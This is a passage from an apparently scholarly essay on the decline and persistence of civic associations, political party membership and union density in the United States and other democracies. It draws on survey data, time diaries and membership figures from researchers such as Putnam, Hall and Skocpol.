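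The gap in membership between more and less educated Americans is old. By Putnam's count, college-educated Americans belonged to an average of 2.8 groups in 1967 and 2.0 in 1993, while the average for people who hadn't finished high school went from 1.4 to 1.1. Both averages fell, if the 1967 figures can be trusted, but people with less schooling started with fewer memberships. There are some recent signs of recovery among people with little schooling or low incomes. People without a high school diploma and people with family incomes under $25,000 were among those whose volunteering grew most, in relative terms, after 2021.

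Professionals who lose a union or a congregation often still have an alumni club, a professional society or a neighborhood association. A meat cutter's union local may be the only association she belongs to.

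## Membership trends outside the United States

Suburbs, television and paid work for married women spread across the rich world after the Second World War, including in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, yet membership held up for decades in most of these countries. This weakens the case that these changes reduced attendance at American club meetings. Political parties, however, lost members almost everywhere in Western Europe, as did many unions and churches.

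### What interviewers ask

Many comparisons between countries rely on the World Values Survey, which has surveyed national samples since 1981, and its sister project, the European Values Study. In the early rounds, interviewers showed people a list of types of voluntary organization and asked which ones they belonged to. From the mid-1990s, World Values Survey interviewers asked whether a person was an active member, an inactive member or not a member of each type. Someone who once paid dues to an environmental group might leave it out when answering the earlier question but call herself an inactive member when answering the later one, so membership would seem to rise even if nobody had joined anything.

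The wording also affects which country ranks highest. In *Civic engagement*, Kenworthy (2017) found the United States at or near the top of the rich democracies in active membership and in the share of people who take part in a group every month. The Nordic countries usually lead when researchers count all members, active or not.

The number of association types that a survey lists can also affect the results. Hall (1999), in *Social Capital in Britain*, compared four surveys in which British adults belonged to an average of 0.73 types of association in 1959, 1.15 in 1973, 0.87 in 1981 and 1.12 in 1990. Hall warned that the 1973 figure might be high because interviewers used an especially long list that year, so the apparent fall of about a quarter by 1981 and the recovery by 1990 may partly reflect the change in the list.

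### Time diaries in four democracies

Time diaries avoid this problem because they don't prompt people with a list of groups. The sociologists Robert Andersen, James Curtis and Edward Grabb used diaries from the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands in *Trends in Civic Association Activity in Four Democracies* (2006). They found that between the 1960s and the 1990s, the time people spent on associations fell in the United States, mainly among women, but generally not in the other three countries.

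In the 1960s American women gave more time to associations than men did, but by the 1990s they gave about the same. Women's growing employment may not explain the change, because British women took jobs too, and those who worked full-time came to spend more time on civic duties. In the diaries that Hall used, their time rose from 2 minutes a day in 1961 to 7 minutes in 1984, while the figure for men who worked full-time fell from 6 to 3.

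American mothers' limited access to paid leave and public childcare does not explain the difference very well, since British mothers had little public childcare either, though many of them worked part-time. The starting points also differed. In 1959 British women belonged to far fewer associations than men, so they had room to catch up. Women's participation ended up close to men's in both countries, after falling in the United States and rising in Britain.

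### Britain's steady average

Between 1959 and 1990, the average number of memberships rose from 0.43 to 1.11 among British women but only from 1.05 to 1.13 among men. Hall thought the main reason was that many more women had gone on to higher education. Women who left school earlier belonged to about as many groups as the average woman had in the 1950s. More schooling also explains a large part of the overall rise. Hall estimated that if people in 1959 had been as educated as people in 1990, they would have averaged 0.94 memberships instead of 0.73.

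The share of British adults who belonged to any association rose only slightly, from 48 percent in 1959 to 52 percent in 1990, while the share who belonged to two or more types rose from 17 to 27 percent. So the average number of memberships rose mostly because people who belonged to associations belonged to more of them.

People who joined organizations in Britain were increasingly middle-class. Upper-middle-class Britons went from an average of 1.13 memberships each to 2.15, and low-skilled manual workers from 0.53 to 0.65. The British average held up partly because the middle class grew. Working-class people joined about as few organizations as their parents had, and factory workers' unions were probably shrinking.

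Later work confirmed the pattern. In *Trends in social capital* (2003), Alan Warde and his co-authors followed the same British people from 1991 to 1998. They found that total membership stayed about the same, though many individuals joined and left, and that membership became more specific to class. When a club's members change every couple of years, they have less time to learn whom they can rely on. In *Social capital in Britain*, an update of Hall's work that shares its main title, Paola Grenier and Karen Wright also found formal participation becoming more concentrated.

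Volunteering in England has since fallen sharply. In the government's Community Life Survey, the share of adults who volunteered through a group at least once a month fell from about 27 percent in 2013–14 to 23 percent in 2019–20, just before the pandemic, and to 16 percent in 2021–22. Hall's finding of "no equivalent erosion" may therefore have held for Britain only until about the turn of the century.

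Hall found that membership held up in Britain but trust fell, as it had in the United States. The share of Britons who thought most people could be trusted dropped from 56 percent in 1959 to 44 percent in 1990. If belonging to groups teaches people to trust each other, as Putnam and Tocqueville supposed, trust should have held up too.

### The Nordic countries and the Netherlands

In the European Values Study of 1999, more than 80 percent of adults in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands belonged to at least one association. The political scientist Bo Rothstein found no general decline in Swedish associations since the 1950s, although some old popular movements, such as temperance societies and free churches, had lost many members. The share of Danes who thought most people could be trusted rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009, while trust was falling in the United States.

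Nordic membership figures include many people who do little more than pay dues. Many belong to a union partly because of its link to unemployment insurance, and never go to a meeting. By the end of the 1990s, Swedish surveys also showed fewer active members, especially among the young.

### After communism

Marc Morjé Howard's *The Weakness of Civil Society in Post-Communist Europe* (2003) used the World Values Survey of the mid-1990s to compare organizational membership in 31 countries. People averaged 2.4 memberships in the older democracies, 1.8 in countries that had recently left other kinds of authoritarian rule, and 0.9 in the post-communist countries.

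Howard gave three reasons for low membership in post-communist countries. Communist governments had pressed people to join official unions and youth leagues, and many came away distrusting organizations in general. People had also relied on close friends to get scarce goods and speak freely, and they kept those friendships after 1989. Finally, many were disappointed by what followed communism and withdrew from public life.

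Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared 157 surveys from 1990 to 2009 in *Associated with the Past?* (2013) and still found a large gap in membership. The gap was greater for people who had spent more years under communism, particularly between the ages of 6 and 17. If this is right, membership should slowly recover as people who grew up later replace them, the opposite of what Putnam expected in the United States.

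Political parties in Central and Eastern Europe are also weak. In *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe*, a volume from the think tank of Europe's main center-right party, Hefele and Muzergues (2026) report that party members typically make up 1 to 3 percent of the population. Parties in the Western Balkans seem to have many more members, but people there often join to get a job or a public service. Members who owe their jobs to a party are harder to recruit for protests against it.

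Few Ukrainians belonged to membership organizations, yet protesters filled the center of Kyiv in 2004 and again in 2013–14. But countries with few such organizations have fewer people experienced in negotiating for a movement or holding the next government to its promises.

### Japan, Brazil and South Africa

Surveys designed around European clubs can miss the groups that matter most elsewhere, such as Japan's neighborhood associations, which clean the streets, run festivals and prepare for earthquakes. Most Japanese households belong to one, but in government figures for about 600 municipalities, the average share that belonged fell from 78 percent in 2010 to about 72 percent in 2020. Families often join almost automatically when they move in, so the fall probably means that quite a few households have actively refused. The political scientist Robert Pekkanen argued in *Japan's Dual Civil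 Society* (2006) that Japanese law had encouraged such small local groups while making it hard for large, independent advocacy organizations to grow.

Around 16 million Brazilians, about one voter in ten, are registered members of a political party, a much higher share than in most of Europe. But people can stay on the rolls for years without paying dues or taking part, and some have discovered that a party enrolled them without asking.

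Many South Africans belong to a stokvel, a savings club whose members pay in every month and take turns receiving the pot, or share it out at the end of the year. The clubs' national association estimates that about 800,000 stokvels have around 11 million members. The association has an interest in a high estimate, and no reliable count goes back far enough to show a trend. A stokvel has most of the features that Olson and Ostrom thought kept a group together, since outsiders get nothing and everyone knows who hasn't paid.

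### The emptying of the parties

Van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke, in *Going, going, . . . gone?* (2012), collected membership figures from parties in 27 European democracies. By the end of the 2000s, party members made up an average of 4.7 percent of the electorate. In the 13 long-established democracies for which they had older figures, the number of members had fallen by nearly half since about 1980.

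| Country | Party members around 1980 | Party members, 2007–09 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.69 million | 0.53 million | −68% |
| Norway | 0.46 million | 0.17 million | −63% |
| France | 1.74 million | 0.81 million | −53% |
| Sweden | 0.51 million | 0.27 million | −47% |
| Italy | 4.07 million | 2.62 million | −36% |
| Germany | 1.96 million | 1.42 million | −27% |
| Greece | 0.23 million | 0.56 million | +149% |
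| Spain | 0.32 million | 1.53 million | +375% |

Greece and Spain had only recently left dictatorship in 1980, so their parties started with almost no members. Germany's decline in party membership is larger than it looks because the 1980 figure covers only West Germany.

Parties count their own members and may exaggerate. Van Biezen and colleagues therefore compared the parties' figures with a 2008 survey that asked people in 23 of the countries whether they belonged to a party, and the two were closely correlated (0.81). In *Party membership in Europe*, Van Haute adds that parties now keep more accurate membership lists, which would mean that some of the recorded decline is not real. She also notes that many studies start in 1945, when membership was exceptionally high. The steepest losses were in the old mass parties. Between 1990 and 2010, the British Conservatives lost 84 percent of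 their members and the Danish Conservatives lost 66 percent.

Since then the trend has become uneven. Dutch parties had 393,066 members at the start of 2025, or 2.9 percent of eligible voters, up from 2.4 percent in early 2021, according to *Ledenaantallen Nederlandse politieke partijen* (2025), a count by the Dutch party research center DNPP. In Germany, the Left party more than doubled its membership in 2025, to about 123,000, while the Christian Democrats (CDU) and Social Democrats (SPD) shrank, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Parteien in Deutschland* (2026). The seven main German parties had 1.28 million members in total at the end of 2025, 8 percent more than a year earlier but still well below the 1980 level. That total is a political scientist's count, relayed in *AfD und Linke lassen die Volksparteien alt aussehen* (2026), an article in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit.

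British parties have recovered more. The Labour Party had 264,754 members at the end of 2025, down by a fifth from a year before, according to LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026). But the Greens had 186,441, and Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, claims more than 270,000, though its accounts don't state the number. On these figures, those three parties alone have about 720,000 members, more than all British parties had in 2008.

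People will still join a party, but they may not stay long. LBC reported that Britain's Labour Party is believed to have had well over 500,000 members in 2020, about twice as many as five years later. Most members also do very little. In one Danish study, six out of seven were inactive. A party can therefore gain 100,000 members during an election campaign and still lack a branch secretary in most towns.

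After 1980, much of Western Europe moved partway toward the pattern that Berman saw in Weimar Germany, as clubs held steady and the old parties lost much of their membership. The comparison is limited, because Western Europe's courts and governments have been far more stable than Weimar's. But Van Haute reports that right-wing populist parties have been gaining members, so much that some scholars call them the new mass parties.

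### Welfare states, generations and subsidies

Evidence from rich countries gives little support to the argument that a generous welfare state crowds out associations. Some critics of government make this argument on the grounds that people who can rely on public insurance have less need to organize help for each other. Kenworthy found no noteworthy link between the size of government and civic engagement among rich countries. British social spending rose from 14 percent of national income in 1951 to 21 percent in 1980 without any fall in membership. With only about twenty rich countries to compare, researchers could easily miss a small effect. Communist states did crowd out associations, but by banning independent ones and replacing them with official ones.

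Putnam's main explanation for the American decline, generational change, does not apply everywhere either. Hall found that in their early thirties, Britons born in the 1940s averaged 1.17 memberships and those born in the 1950s averaged 1.00, compared with 0.94 for those born between the wars. After he adjusted for education, the 1950s generation still looked about as engaged at that age as the interwar generation. His data ended when the oldest people born in the 1950s were 40, so he couldn't tell whether that generation kept joining in middle age. British children also grew up with television, so if television made a generation of Americans stop joining, some other factor absent in Britain must have contributed.

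State subsidies may be part of what has kept some European clubs going. Danish law obliges local councils to provide clubs with premises and to support activities for members under 25. Hall gave a similar explanation for Britain, where governments have long paid voluntary groups to deliver social services. He offered it as a strong hypothesis, since he had no similar country without the policy for comparison. Clubs that rely on subsidies also run the risk that Youngstown's clubs ran by relying on the steel companies. A sports club that depends on the council for its hall may hesitate to lend it to people protesting against the council.

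Subsidies did not stop party membership from declining, even where governments designed them to. German parties receive public money partly in proportion to the dues and donations they collect, but they still lost more than a quarter of their members. Dutch parties also receive more money if they have more members, but Geert Wilders's Freedom Party has no members and won the most seats in the 2023 election.

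Americans' habits and working hours can't explain why parties emptied in countries where other associations did not. Van Biezen and colleagues thought most parties had become relatively unconcerned about their memberships and more interested in reaching voters through professional campaigning and marketing. Party leaders once needed thousands of members to knock on doors and fund the party, but with television, consultants and public funding, they could lose half of those members and still win elections.

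## From chapters with members to advocacy groups with staff

American associations began to operate without active members at about the same time as Europe's parties did. In the early twentieth century, someone who wanted to change national policy on children's welfare would probably have travelled the country founding local chapters. By the 1970s, someone with the same aim was more likely to apply for a grant, hire researchers and lawyers, and open an office in Washington. The older kind of group, a membership federation, joins local chapters into state and national bodies run largely by elected members. The newer kind, a professional advocacy group, has paid staff and supporters who rarely meet.

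### How a federation spread and ran itself

In November 1868 David Royal joined the Knights of Pythias, a fraternal order (a men's society with rituals and lodges), in Wilmington, Delaware. The next spring he moved to Minneapolis, which had no lodge, and got a job building railway cars. He talked about the order to his workmates until he had 13 names, and wrote to its national head, Samuel Read. Read sent him application forms and instructions, and told him that another member, Jacob Heisser, had just arrived from Indianapolis and written with the same idea. The two strangers called a meeting, and in July 1870 Read came to Minneapolis to help open the lodge.

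In *A Nation of Organizers*, Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000) use Royal's account to explain how associations spread among people who kept moving. A new lodge elected officers, met regularly and collected dues, a share of which went to the bodies above it. Once a state had five to twelve lodges, they could usually apply to form a state body. Elected delegates attended the state and national conventions that governed the order. The Odd Fellows, an older fraternal order, had modelled this arrangement on the U.S. Constitution, and many other groups copied them.

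In return for dues, state and national officers visited lodges, put them in touch with each other, and sometimes excused them from part of their payments in a bad year. If a hall burned down, the officers asked other lodges for money.

This support may have helped chapters to last. Skocpol and colleagues looked for groups in directories of eight small cities, published roughly ten years apart between about 1890 and 1920. On average, 60 percent of the chapters of the largest federations appeared in three directories in a row or in the last two, compared with 19 percent of groups with no wider ties. But the largest federations were by definition the ones that had succeeded. The figure for chapters of smaller federations was 30 percent, only somewhat higher than for purely local groups, so having a head office did not ensure that a chapter would last.

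### The American Legion and the GI Bill

The American Legion, a veterans' federation founded after the First World War, used its national, state and local organizations to win the GI Bill of 1944. University presidents and liberal officials had favored versions that would have paid for few veterans to attend college. According to *Associations Without Members*, Skocpol's essay in The American Prospect, the Legion drafted a bill that offered every returning veteran up to four years of education after high school, along with business loans and mortgages. Thousands of local posts and dozens of state organizations then campaigned for it, so even conservative members of Congress heard from voters at home.

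Veterans could use the GI Bill without joining the Legion, so Olson would have expected few people to pay for the campaign to pass it. But the Legion already had members who paid dues for other reasons, such as companionship. Skocpol noted in The American Prospect (2004) that the Legion's leaders also hoped to recruit some of the 16 million Americans who had served in the war.

Skocpol contrasts this success with the 1994 defeat of President Bill Clinton's health insurance plan, when hundreds of business and professional groups lobbied but no comparable federation rallied the public behind a plan. The comparison probably gives the Legion too much credit, because Congress passed the GI Bill during a popular war and no industry stood to lose as much from it as insurers could lose from Clinton's plan. The Legion also did not serve all veterans equally. Many of its southern posts were segregated,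 and southern officials kept many Black veterans from using the law's benefits.

### How large the federations were

Skocpol's research group searched directories and histories for every American association, apart from churches and political parties, that had ever enrolled at least 1 percent of adults. For single-sex groups the threshold was 1 percent of men or of women. They found 58, of which 46 had reached that size before the 1940s. Of those 46, 34 had local, state and national levels.

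Many of these associations recruited across class lines, so a factory worker might serve on a committee with a lawyer. A large federation could have 15,000 chapters, each with at least 12 officers and committee leaders, for a total of at least 180,000 posts. In *Voice and Inequality*, Skocpol estimated that 3 to 5 percent of American adults held such a post in the 20 largest federations in 1955.

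Some newer associations also had hundreds of thousands of members, but far fewer places for them to meet. *Associations Without Members* gives figures for several, from which one can work out the average number of members per local group:

| Association | Members | Local groups | Members per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Federation of Women's Clubs, 1955 | 826,000 | 15,168 | about 54 |
| National Organization for Women, 1993 | 280,000 | 800 | 350 |
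| National Audubon Society, 1990s | 600,000 | just over 500 | about 1,200 |
| Sierra Club, 1990 | 565,000 | 378 | about 1,500 |

A club of 54 people can fit in a church hall, and most of them will know each other, but a Sierra Club group with 1,500 listed members can work only if most of them never attend meetings.

### Why organizers stopped building chapters

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), Skocpol argued that the shift came suddenly, after the mid-1960s, and that educated people led it. Putnam had hoped that individual volunteers could revive civic life one by one, but Skocpol rejected that approach, according to Washington Monthly. She thought that the kinds of organizations ordinary people joined depended heavily on what leaders built.

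Her best evidence on timing comes from the Massachusetts state senate, whose 40 members have reported their affiliations in the same format since 1920. Until 1960, at least four-fifths of them listed a fraternal, veterans' or similar association. After 1965 they began to list advocacy groups and the boards of nonprofit institutions instead, and male senators dropped fraternal and veterans' groups sooner than other men in the state. Politicians list the affiliations they think will impress people, so the records are better evidence of which groups carried prestige than of how senators spent their time.

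Skocpol gives several reasons for the change. Almost all the old federations excluded people by race, and most separated men from women. In a 1997 survey, 90 percent of Americans said they would be very unlikely to join a group with a history of racial discrimination. The Vietnam War also divided educated young men from the older veterans who ran many lodges. As more married women took jobs, they had less time to run their own associations or help with their husbands' groups.

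New federal laws drew activists to Washington. A 1969 law required agencies to report on how their projects would affect the environment. Environmental groups that wanted to influence these reports needed experts, and their staffs grew quickly. The number of national associations of all kinds rose from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990.

Organizers had also found other sources of money. In the nineteenth century Frances Willard built up the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, by travelling constantly to recruit people to set up chapters. When Marian Wright Edelman founded the Children's Defense Fund in the early 1970s to lobby for poor children, she got foundation grants and hired researchers and lobbyists. John Gardner started Common Cause, which campaigns for cleaner government, with donations from wealthy friends and letters to people on mailing lists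 he had bought. Supporters recruited by mail suit a busy director because, as two political scientists quoted by Skocpol put it, they "contribute without 'meddling.'"

A group funded by grants depends on its funders, much as Youngstown's clubs depended on the steel companies. If a few foundations lose interest, or a government frightens them, the group may have to close even if millions of people agree with it.

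Some conservative groups kept building chapters, including the National Rifle Association and the National Right to Life Committee, which opposes abortion. Skocpol thinks this was partly because conservatives felt shut out of Washington in the 1960s and 1970s and saw less to gain from lobbying there.

*The Space Between* (2019), a Social Capital Project report by Republicans on the congressional Joint Economic Committee, puts more weight on government programs and markets. Fraternal orders had attracted working people by offering life insurance, which insurance companies were selling for less by the 1930s. The report also cites an estimate that New Deal programs displaced about 30 percent of charitable spending by churches and other faith-based groups. The insurance explanation fits Olson's theory, since a lodge that loses its selective incentive should lose members. But the report's account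 doesn't explain the timing well, because the associations Putnam counted kept growing until about 1960, by which time both Social Security and commercial insurance were well established.

### Did staff replace members?

*Replacing Members with Managers* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) found that membership groups and professional groups both multiplied, but that the balance between them hardly changed. The paper used the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of national groups, to test whether professional groups had pushed membership groups aside, which would have given them a growing share of advocacy organizations. Between 1968 and 1998, groups with members always made up between 59 and 69 percent of organizations concerned with public affairs. Staff-only groups had their largest share in 1968, before they were said to have displaced membership groups.

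The sociologists then looked at groups working on peace, women's issues and human rights. The more membership groups a field had, the more staff-only groups people founded in it the following year. In peace and human rights, staff-only groups were also followed by more membership groups. The only hint of competition was among women's groups before 1978. Staff-only organizations can help membership groups directly. The Industrial Areas Foundation, for example, has no individual members but trains organizers and supports local alliances of congregations.

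These counts include each organization once, whatever its size. If the General Federation of Women's Clubs had lost half its clubs, it would still have counted as one membership group. In the directory, people who only mail a check also count as members if the group counts them. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that the meaning of membership might have changed, which their data couldn't measure well. They found that the share of membership groups with any state, regional or local chapters rose from about 21 percent in 1974 to over 40 percent in 1998. That rise doesn't fit Skocpol's argument well, though a group with three chapters counts the same as one with 15,000.

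Both sides could therefore be right, since advocacy groups with members may have held their share of new causes while the huge older federations, many of them mainly social, lost theirs.

Membership groups look much weaker if one counts every organization that lobbies. In *Organizations and the Democratic Representation of Interests* (2015), the political scientist Kay Lehman Schlozman and her co-authors examined more than 33,000 organizations active in national politics between 1981 and 2011. By 2011, barely a quarter of the organizations active in Washington were membership associations, and fewer than half of those had individuals as members. But nearly two-thirds of the organizations without members were corporations, so a worker who wants to influence Congress competes mainly with companies, and much less with advocacy groups like the Children's Defense Fund.

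### What staff can win

Groups run by professional staff have won a great deal. Lawyers for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which has no members, argued *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. In *The New Liberalism* (1999), the political scientist Jeffrey Berry found that citizen groups, mostly run by professionals, increasingly beat business in Congress on issues such as the environment.

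Berry also found that these gains crowded out lobbying by unions and others who spoke for blue-collar Americans, and that liberal citizen groups became less likely to join campaigns for redistributive programs. Skocpol, who reports his findings, thinks this is because the people who send them checks are mostly well educated and well off. A professional group could therefore be very good at protecting a river but have little reason to campaign for the meat cutters who live beside it.

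Paid staff don't necessarily make volunteers passive. Kleidman (1994) studied several campaign organizations and found that staff sometimes discouraged volunteers or did their work for them, and sometimes helped them do more. The effect seems to depend largely on what staff ask volunteers to do.

### Mobilizing and organizing

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared chapters of two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors. The chapters she compared were in similar places but had very different numbers of active people. In some of the less active chapters, a few dedicated leaders did most of the work themselves. In others, leaders tried to get as many people as possible to do something easy, such as signing a petition, which Han calls mobilizing. The most active chapters did this too, but their leaders also gave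 volunteers responsibility for real decisions, had them work with other people and coached them, which she calls organizing.

Suppose a chapter needs 100 people at a public hearing. If 2 percent of the people it emails turn up, it has to email 5,000. The next time it needs a crowd, it has to email all of them again, and some will have stopped opening the messages. Another chapter might have ten volunteers who can each bring ten people they know. Finding and training those volunteers could take a year, but afterwards they can bring a crowd again and debate what the chapter should demand.

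This agrees with the Hong Kong experiment, in which paying students to attend one march had a lasting effect only where many of their classmates received the same offer. Han's evidence is limited because she compared only a few chapters, and good organizers may choose chapters where people are already keen. Organizing also takes time, so workers who have just learned that their plant has closed may have to start with whatever contact list they can find.

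### Canvassers and hired grassroots campaigns

Advocacy groups can also pay outsiders to find supporters. For *Activism, Inc.* (2006), the sociologist Dana Fisher followed young people who knocked on doors for an organization she called the People's Project, which raised money and recruited members for several well-known groups at once. Many canvassers quit quickly, worn out by long hours and quotas. The people they signed up would not see them again, and the canvassers usually had no lasting place in the groups they represented. Fisher thought that progressive groups were wasting a generation of potential leaders this way. A canvass can still keep a group solvent, and some canvassers go on to careers in politics.

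Companies buy similar help. Edward Walker, one of the sociologists who doubted that staff had displaced members, described the business in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014). Corporations and trade associations hire consultants to find citizens who will write to officials or speak at hearings on the client's side. Most of these citizens are real and many mean what they say, so the campaigns aren't always fake. But consultants look for people likely to respond, who are usually already active in politics. When a campaign ends, the consultant keeps the list of participants, who often have no group to go back to.

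### The Tea Party, Indivisible and the Democratic Socialists

In 2009 conservatives began forming local Tea Party groups. Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson counted about 1,000 of them in *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012). Most members were older, white and fairly well off. They met regularly in places such as libraries and restaurants, invited speakers and kept watch on their representatives, much as chapters of the old federations might have done.

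The Tea Party never became a federation, however. Local groups did not elect a national leadership, and professionally run organizations such as FreedomWorks spoke to the media and raised money in the movement's name. Many local groups had stopped meeting before President Obama left office, and some of their members had moved into local Republican committees. FreedomWorks closed in 2024.

Indivisible began in December 2016 as an online guide in which former congressional staffers explained how to use the Tea Party's methods against Trump's agenda. Nearly 6,000 local groups had registered within a year, though some existed mostly on paper. Researchers who visited such groups found that middle-aged, college-educated women ran many of them. The Tea Party and Indivisible both started soon after their side lost the presidency, which fits Skocpol's idea that people build local groups when they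 feel shut out of Washington.

Indivisible reported a surge of new groups in 2025, the year of the first No Kings demonstrations. A registration shows only that somebody filled in a form, so it is unclear how many of these groups were still meeting in 2026. Like the Tea Party's local groups, Indivisible's run their own affairs and can disagree with the national office, but they don't elect the national leaders.

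The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) came closer to the old model. According to Purucker (2026), it grew from about 6,500 members in 2014 to 95,000 in 2021. Its members fund it and elect its leaders, and its chapters belong to a national body with a constitution. But people tend to join individually online, whereas David Royal's recruits joined because a workmate asked them. Most members are mainly inactive, and a small group of committed activists tends to dominate the chapters. Purucker thinks DSA could offer a form of membership between inactivity and full commitment, in which people contribute something useful without giving up most of their evenings. Lodges offered this kind of membership to, for example, a railway worker who could spare one night a month and was willing to be treasurer.

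## Union decline and the political voice of workers

Most American unions still work much like the old federations, but a local usually exists only where most workers at a workplace have chosen it, and it can disappear when that workplace closes. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American employees in the mid-1950s to one in ten now.

### Seventy years of union density

In 1935 Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organize. Union density rose from 12.8 percent that year to 34.2 percent in 1945 and was still 33.5 percent in 1954, according to Romero and Whittaker's *A Brief Examination of Union Membership Data* (2023). Membership kept rising until 1979, when it reached about 21 million, but employment grew faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10.0 percent of employees, down from 17.7 million,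 or 20.1 percent, in 1983.

Most of the losses were in private firms. The last column of the table gives the average for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

| Year | US private sector | US public sector | OECD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 35.7% | 11.6% | no figure |
| 1975 | 21.7% | 39.6% | 33% |
| 1985 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 30% |
| 2025 | 5.9% | 32.9% | 15% (2023–24) |

The older private-sector figures come from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. They are based on unions' financial reports through 1972 and on a household survey from 1973. The switch produced an implausible fall of 2.8 points in one year, so the true decline between 1953 and 1975 was probably a little smaller than the table shows.

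Government employees organized later than private-sector workers. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Percentage of workforce that is a member of a union, public sector*, the share of them in unions jumps from 10.6 percent in 1961 to 24.3 percent in 1962, probably because the compilers began to count employee associations, such as those of teachers. The share then grew to 40.2 percent in 1976, and this growth looks real because many states had by then allowed public employees to bargain collectively. Government employees are now about 15 percent of the workforce and half of all union members.

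### Countries that kept their members

The OECD average counts every employee equally, so the large and mostly nonunion American workforce pulls it down. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues found that density had been fairly stable since the mid-1970s in Canada, Norway and South Korea, where it stayed low, and had risen in Iceland and Belgium. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* reports that density has risen since 1985 only in Iceland, Chile and Spain. The lists may differ because they start in different years. Chile was still a dictatorship in 1985 and Spain had been one until the 1970s, so their unions started from a low level.

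Union density is 90 percent in Iceland and above 60 percent in Sweden and Denmark. Unemployment insurance helps to explain this, as it does in Belgium, but Norway's unions don't have that advantage. Kjellberg (2025) points to the role of employers. Most Nordic employees work for firms in employers' associations, which have bargained with unions under basic agreements since 1899 in Denmark and the 1930s in Norway and Sweden. As a result, managers in large parts of the economy do not oppose union membership.

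Canada is a more useful comparison for the United States because its economy and exposure to imports are similar. In 2025 its union density was nearly three times the U.S. rate, according to CEPR's *Union membership stagnated in 2025*.

### How density falls when nobody quits

Suppose a town has a packing plant with 1,000 workers, all in the union, and 3,000 workers in other firms, none in a union. Union density is 25 percent. The plant keeps its 1,000 jobs for 25 years, while jobs in the other firms grow by 2.8 percent a year, to about 6,000. Density falls to 14 percent, though no local has closed and no member has left.

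Employment at unionized firms in the United States fell by an average of 2.9 percent a year between 1973 and 1998, while employment at other firms grew by 2.8 percent a year, according to figures from the economist Henry Farber and the sociologist Bruce Western cited in the blog post *What Happened to American Unions?* In *Round Up the Usual Suspects* (2000), Farber and Western conclude that this difference in growth caused most of the decline in private-sector union density, and that changes in union organizing had relatively little effect.

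Private-sector union density was 24.5 percent in 1973. At these growth rates, and with no new organizing, it would have fallen to about 7 percent by 1998, when it was actually 9.5 percent. To keep density at 24.5 percent, unions would have had to organize about 1 percent of the private workforce every year. By the Economic Policy Institute's count, the share of the workforce that voted for a union and then won a first contract was 0.46 percent a year in 1966–68 and 0.17 percent in 1978–80.

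If unions had kept organizing at the pace of the late 1960s, density in 1998 would have been about 14 percent. By this rough estimate, which treats the growth rates as constant, the collapse of organizing explains about a third of the 15-point fall in density. The other two-thirds came from unionized firms growing more slowly than other firms.

But firms have some control over where their jobs grow. The Economic Policy Institute notes that some companies closed unionized plants and opened nonunion ones. *Sluggish Institutions in a Dynamic World* (Hirsch 2008) offers a different explanation, that unions in effect tax a company's earnings and slow its response to shocks, so unionized firms do badly in competitive markets. Both explanations can be true of the same firm, and the growth figures don't distinguish between them.

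### Factories, imports and employers

The Economic Policy Institute attributes less than a fifth of union decline to the most familiar explanation, the loss of manufacturing. Unions also lost ground in utilities, construction, grocery stores and bus transportation, which face little foreign competition. Kollmeyer gives changes in the labor market a larger role. Counting demographic as well as industrial change, he estimates that they cut union density in advanced countries by 9 to 13 points between 1960 and 2015. An OECD analysis finds that changes in the makeup of the workforce generally explain only a small part of the decline. Estimates vary with what researchers count as a change in the workforce, but none explains why Canada and the United States diverged.

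Employers' behavior explains more of that gap. American workers usually have to win an election before a union can bargain for them. As Naidu (2022) describes in *Is There Any Future for a US Labor Movement?*, at least 30 percent of the workers in a unit have to sign cards asking for an election, and then a majority has to vote for the union, unless the employer has agreed to accept signed cards instead. Managers can campaign against the union during working hours and keep its organizers off the premises. If the union wins, it gets a contract only about half the time, and after a year without one the workers can vote it out.

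Workers won about 80 percent of union representation elections in the 1940s, but by 1977 they were losing more than half. The penalties for illegal conduct by employers, such as firing activists, were too small to deter employers. Complaints of such conduct rose sevenfold between 1950 and 1980, and the number of consulting firms that specialized in fighting unions grew from a handful to hundreds during the 1970s, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

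Weak law alone can't explain the timing of union decline, since employers had won most of these legal advantages by 1947 but made full use of them only in the 1970s. The Reagan administration also explains less than people often suppose. Organizing dropped sharply in 1981, just before President Reagan confronted striking air traffic controllers, and Farber and Western found little evidence that changes in how officials applied labor law later in the decade reduced it further.

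### The right to strike

When McDonald's opened in Denmark in the 1980s, it refused to pay the wages in the hotel and restaurant union's agreement. In late 1988 and early 1989, sixteen other unions struck in support. Dockworkers left the company's equipment in its containers, printers would not print its menus and cups, and truckers stopped delivering its food and beer. McDonald's soon gave in. Naidu uses the episode to explain why Nordic unions can be powerful without striking often.

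Most of this would be illegal in the United States. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 bars workers from striking to help workers at another company or for political aims. Since the late 1970s, American employers have also been much more willing to replace strikers permanently. Naidu cites research by Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, who found that strikers' wages tended to rise after strikes before 1982 but have tended to fall after strikes since then.

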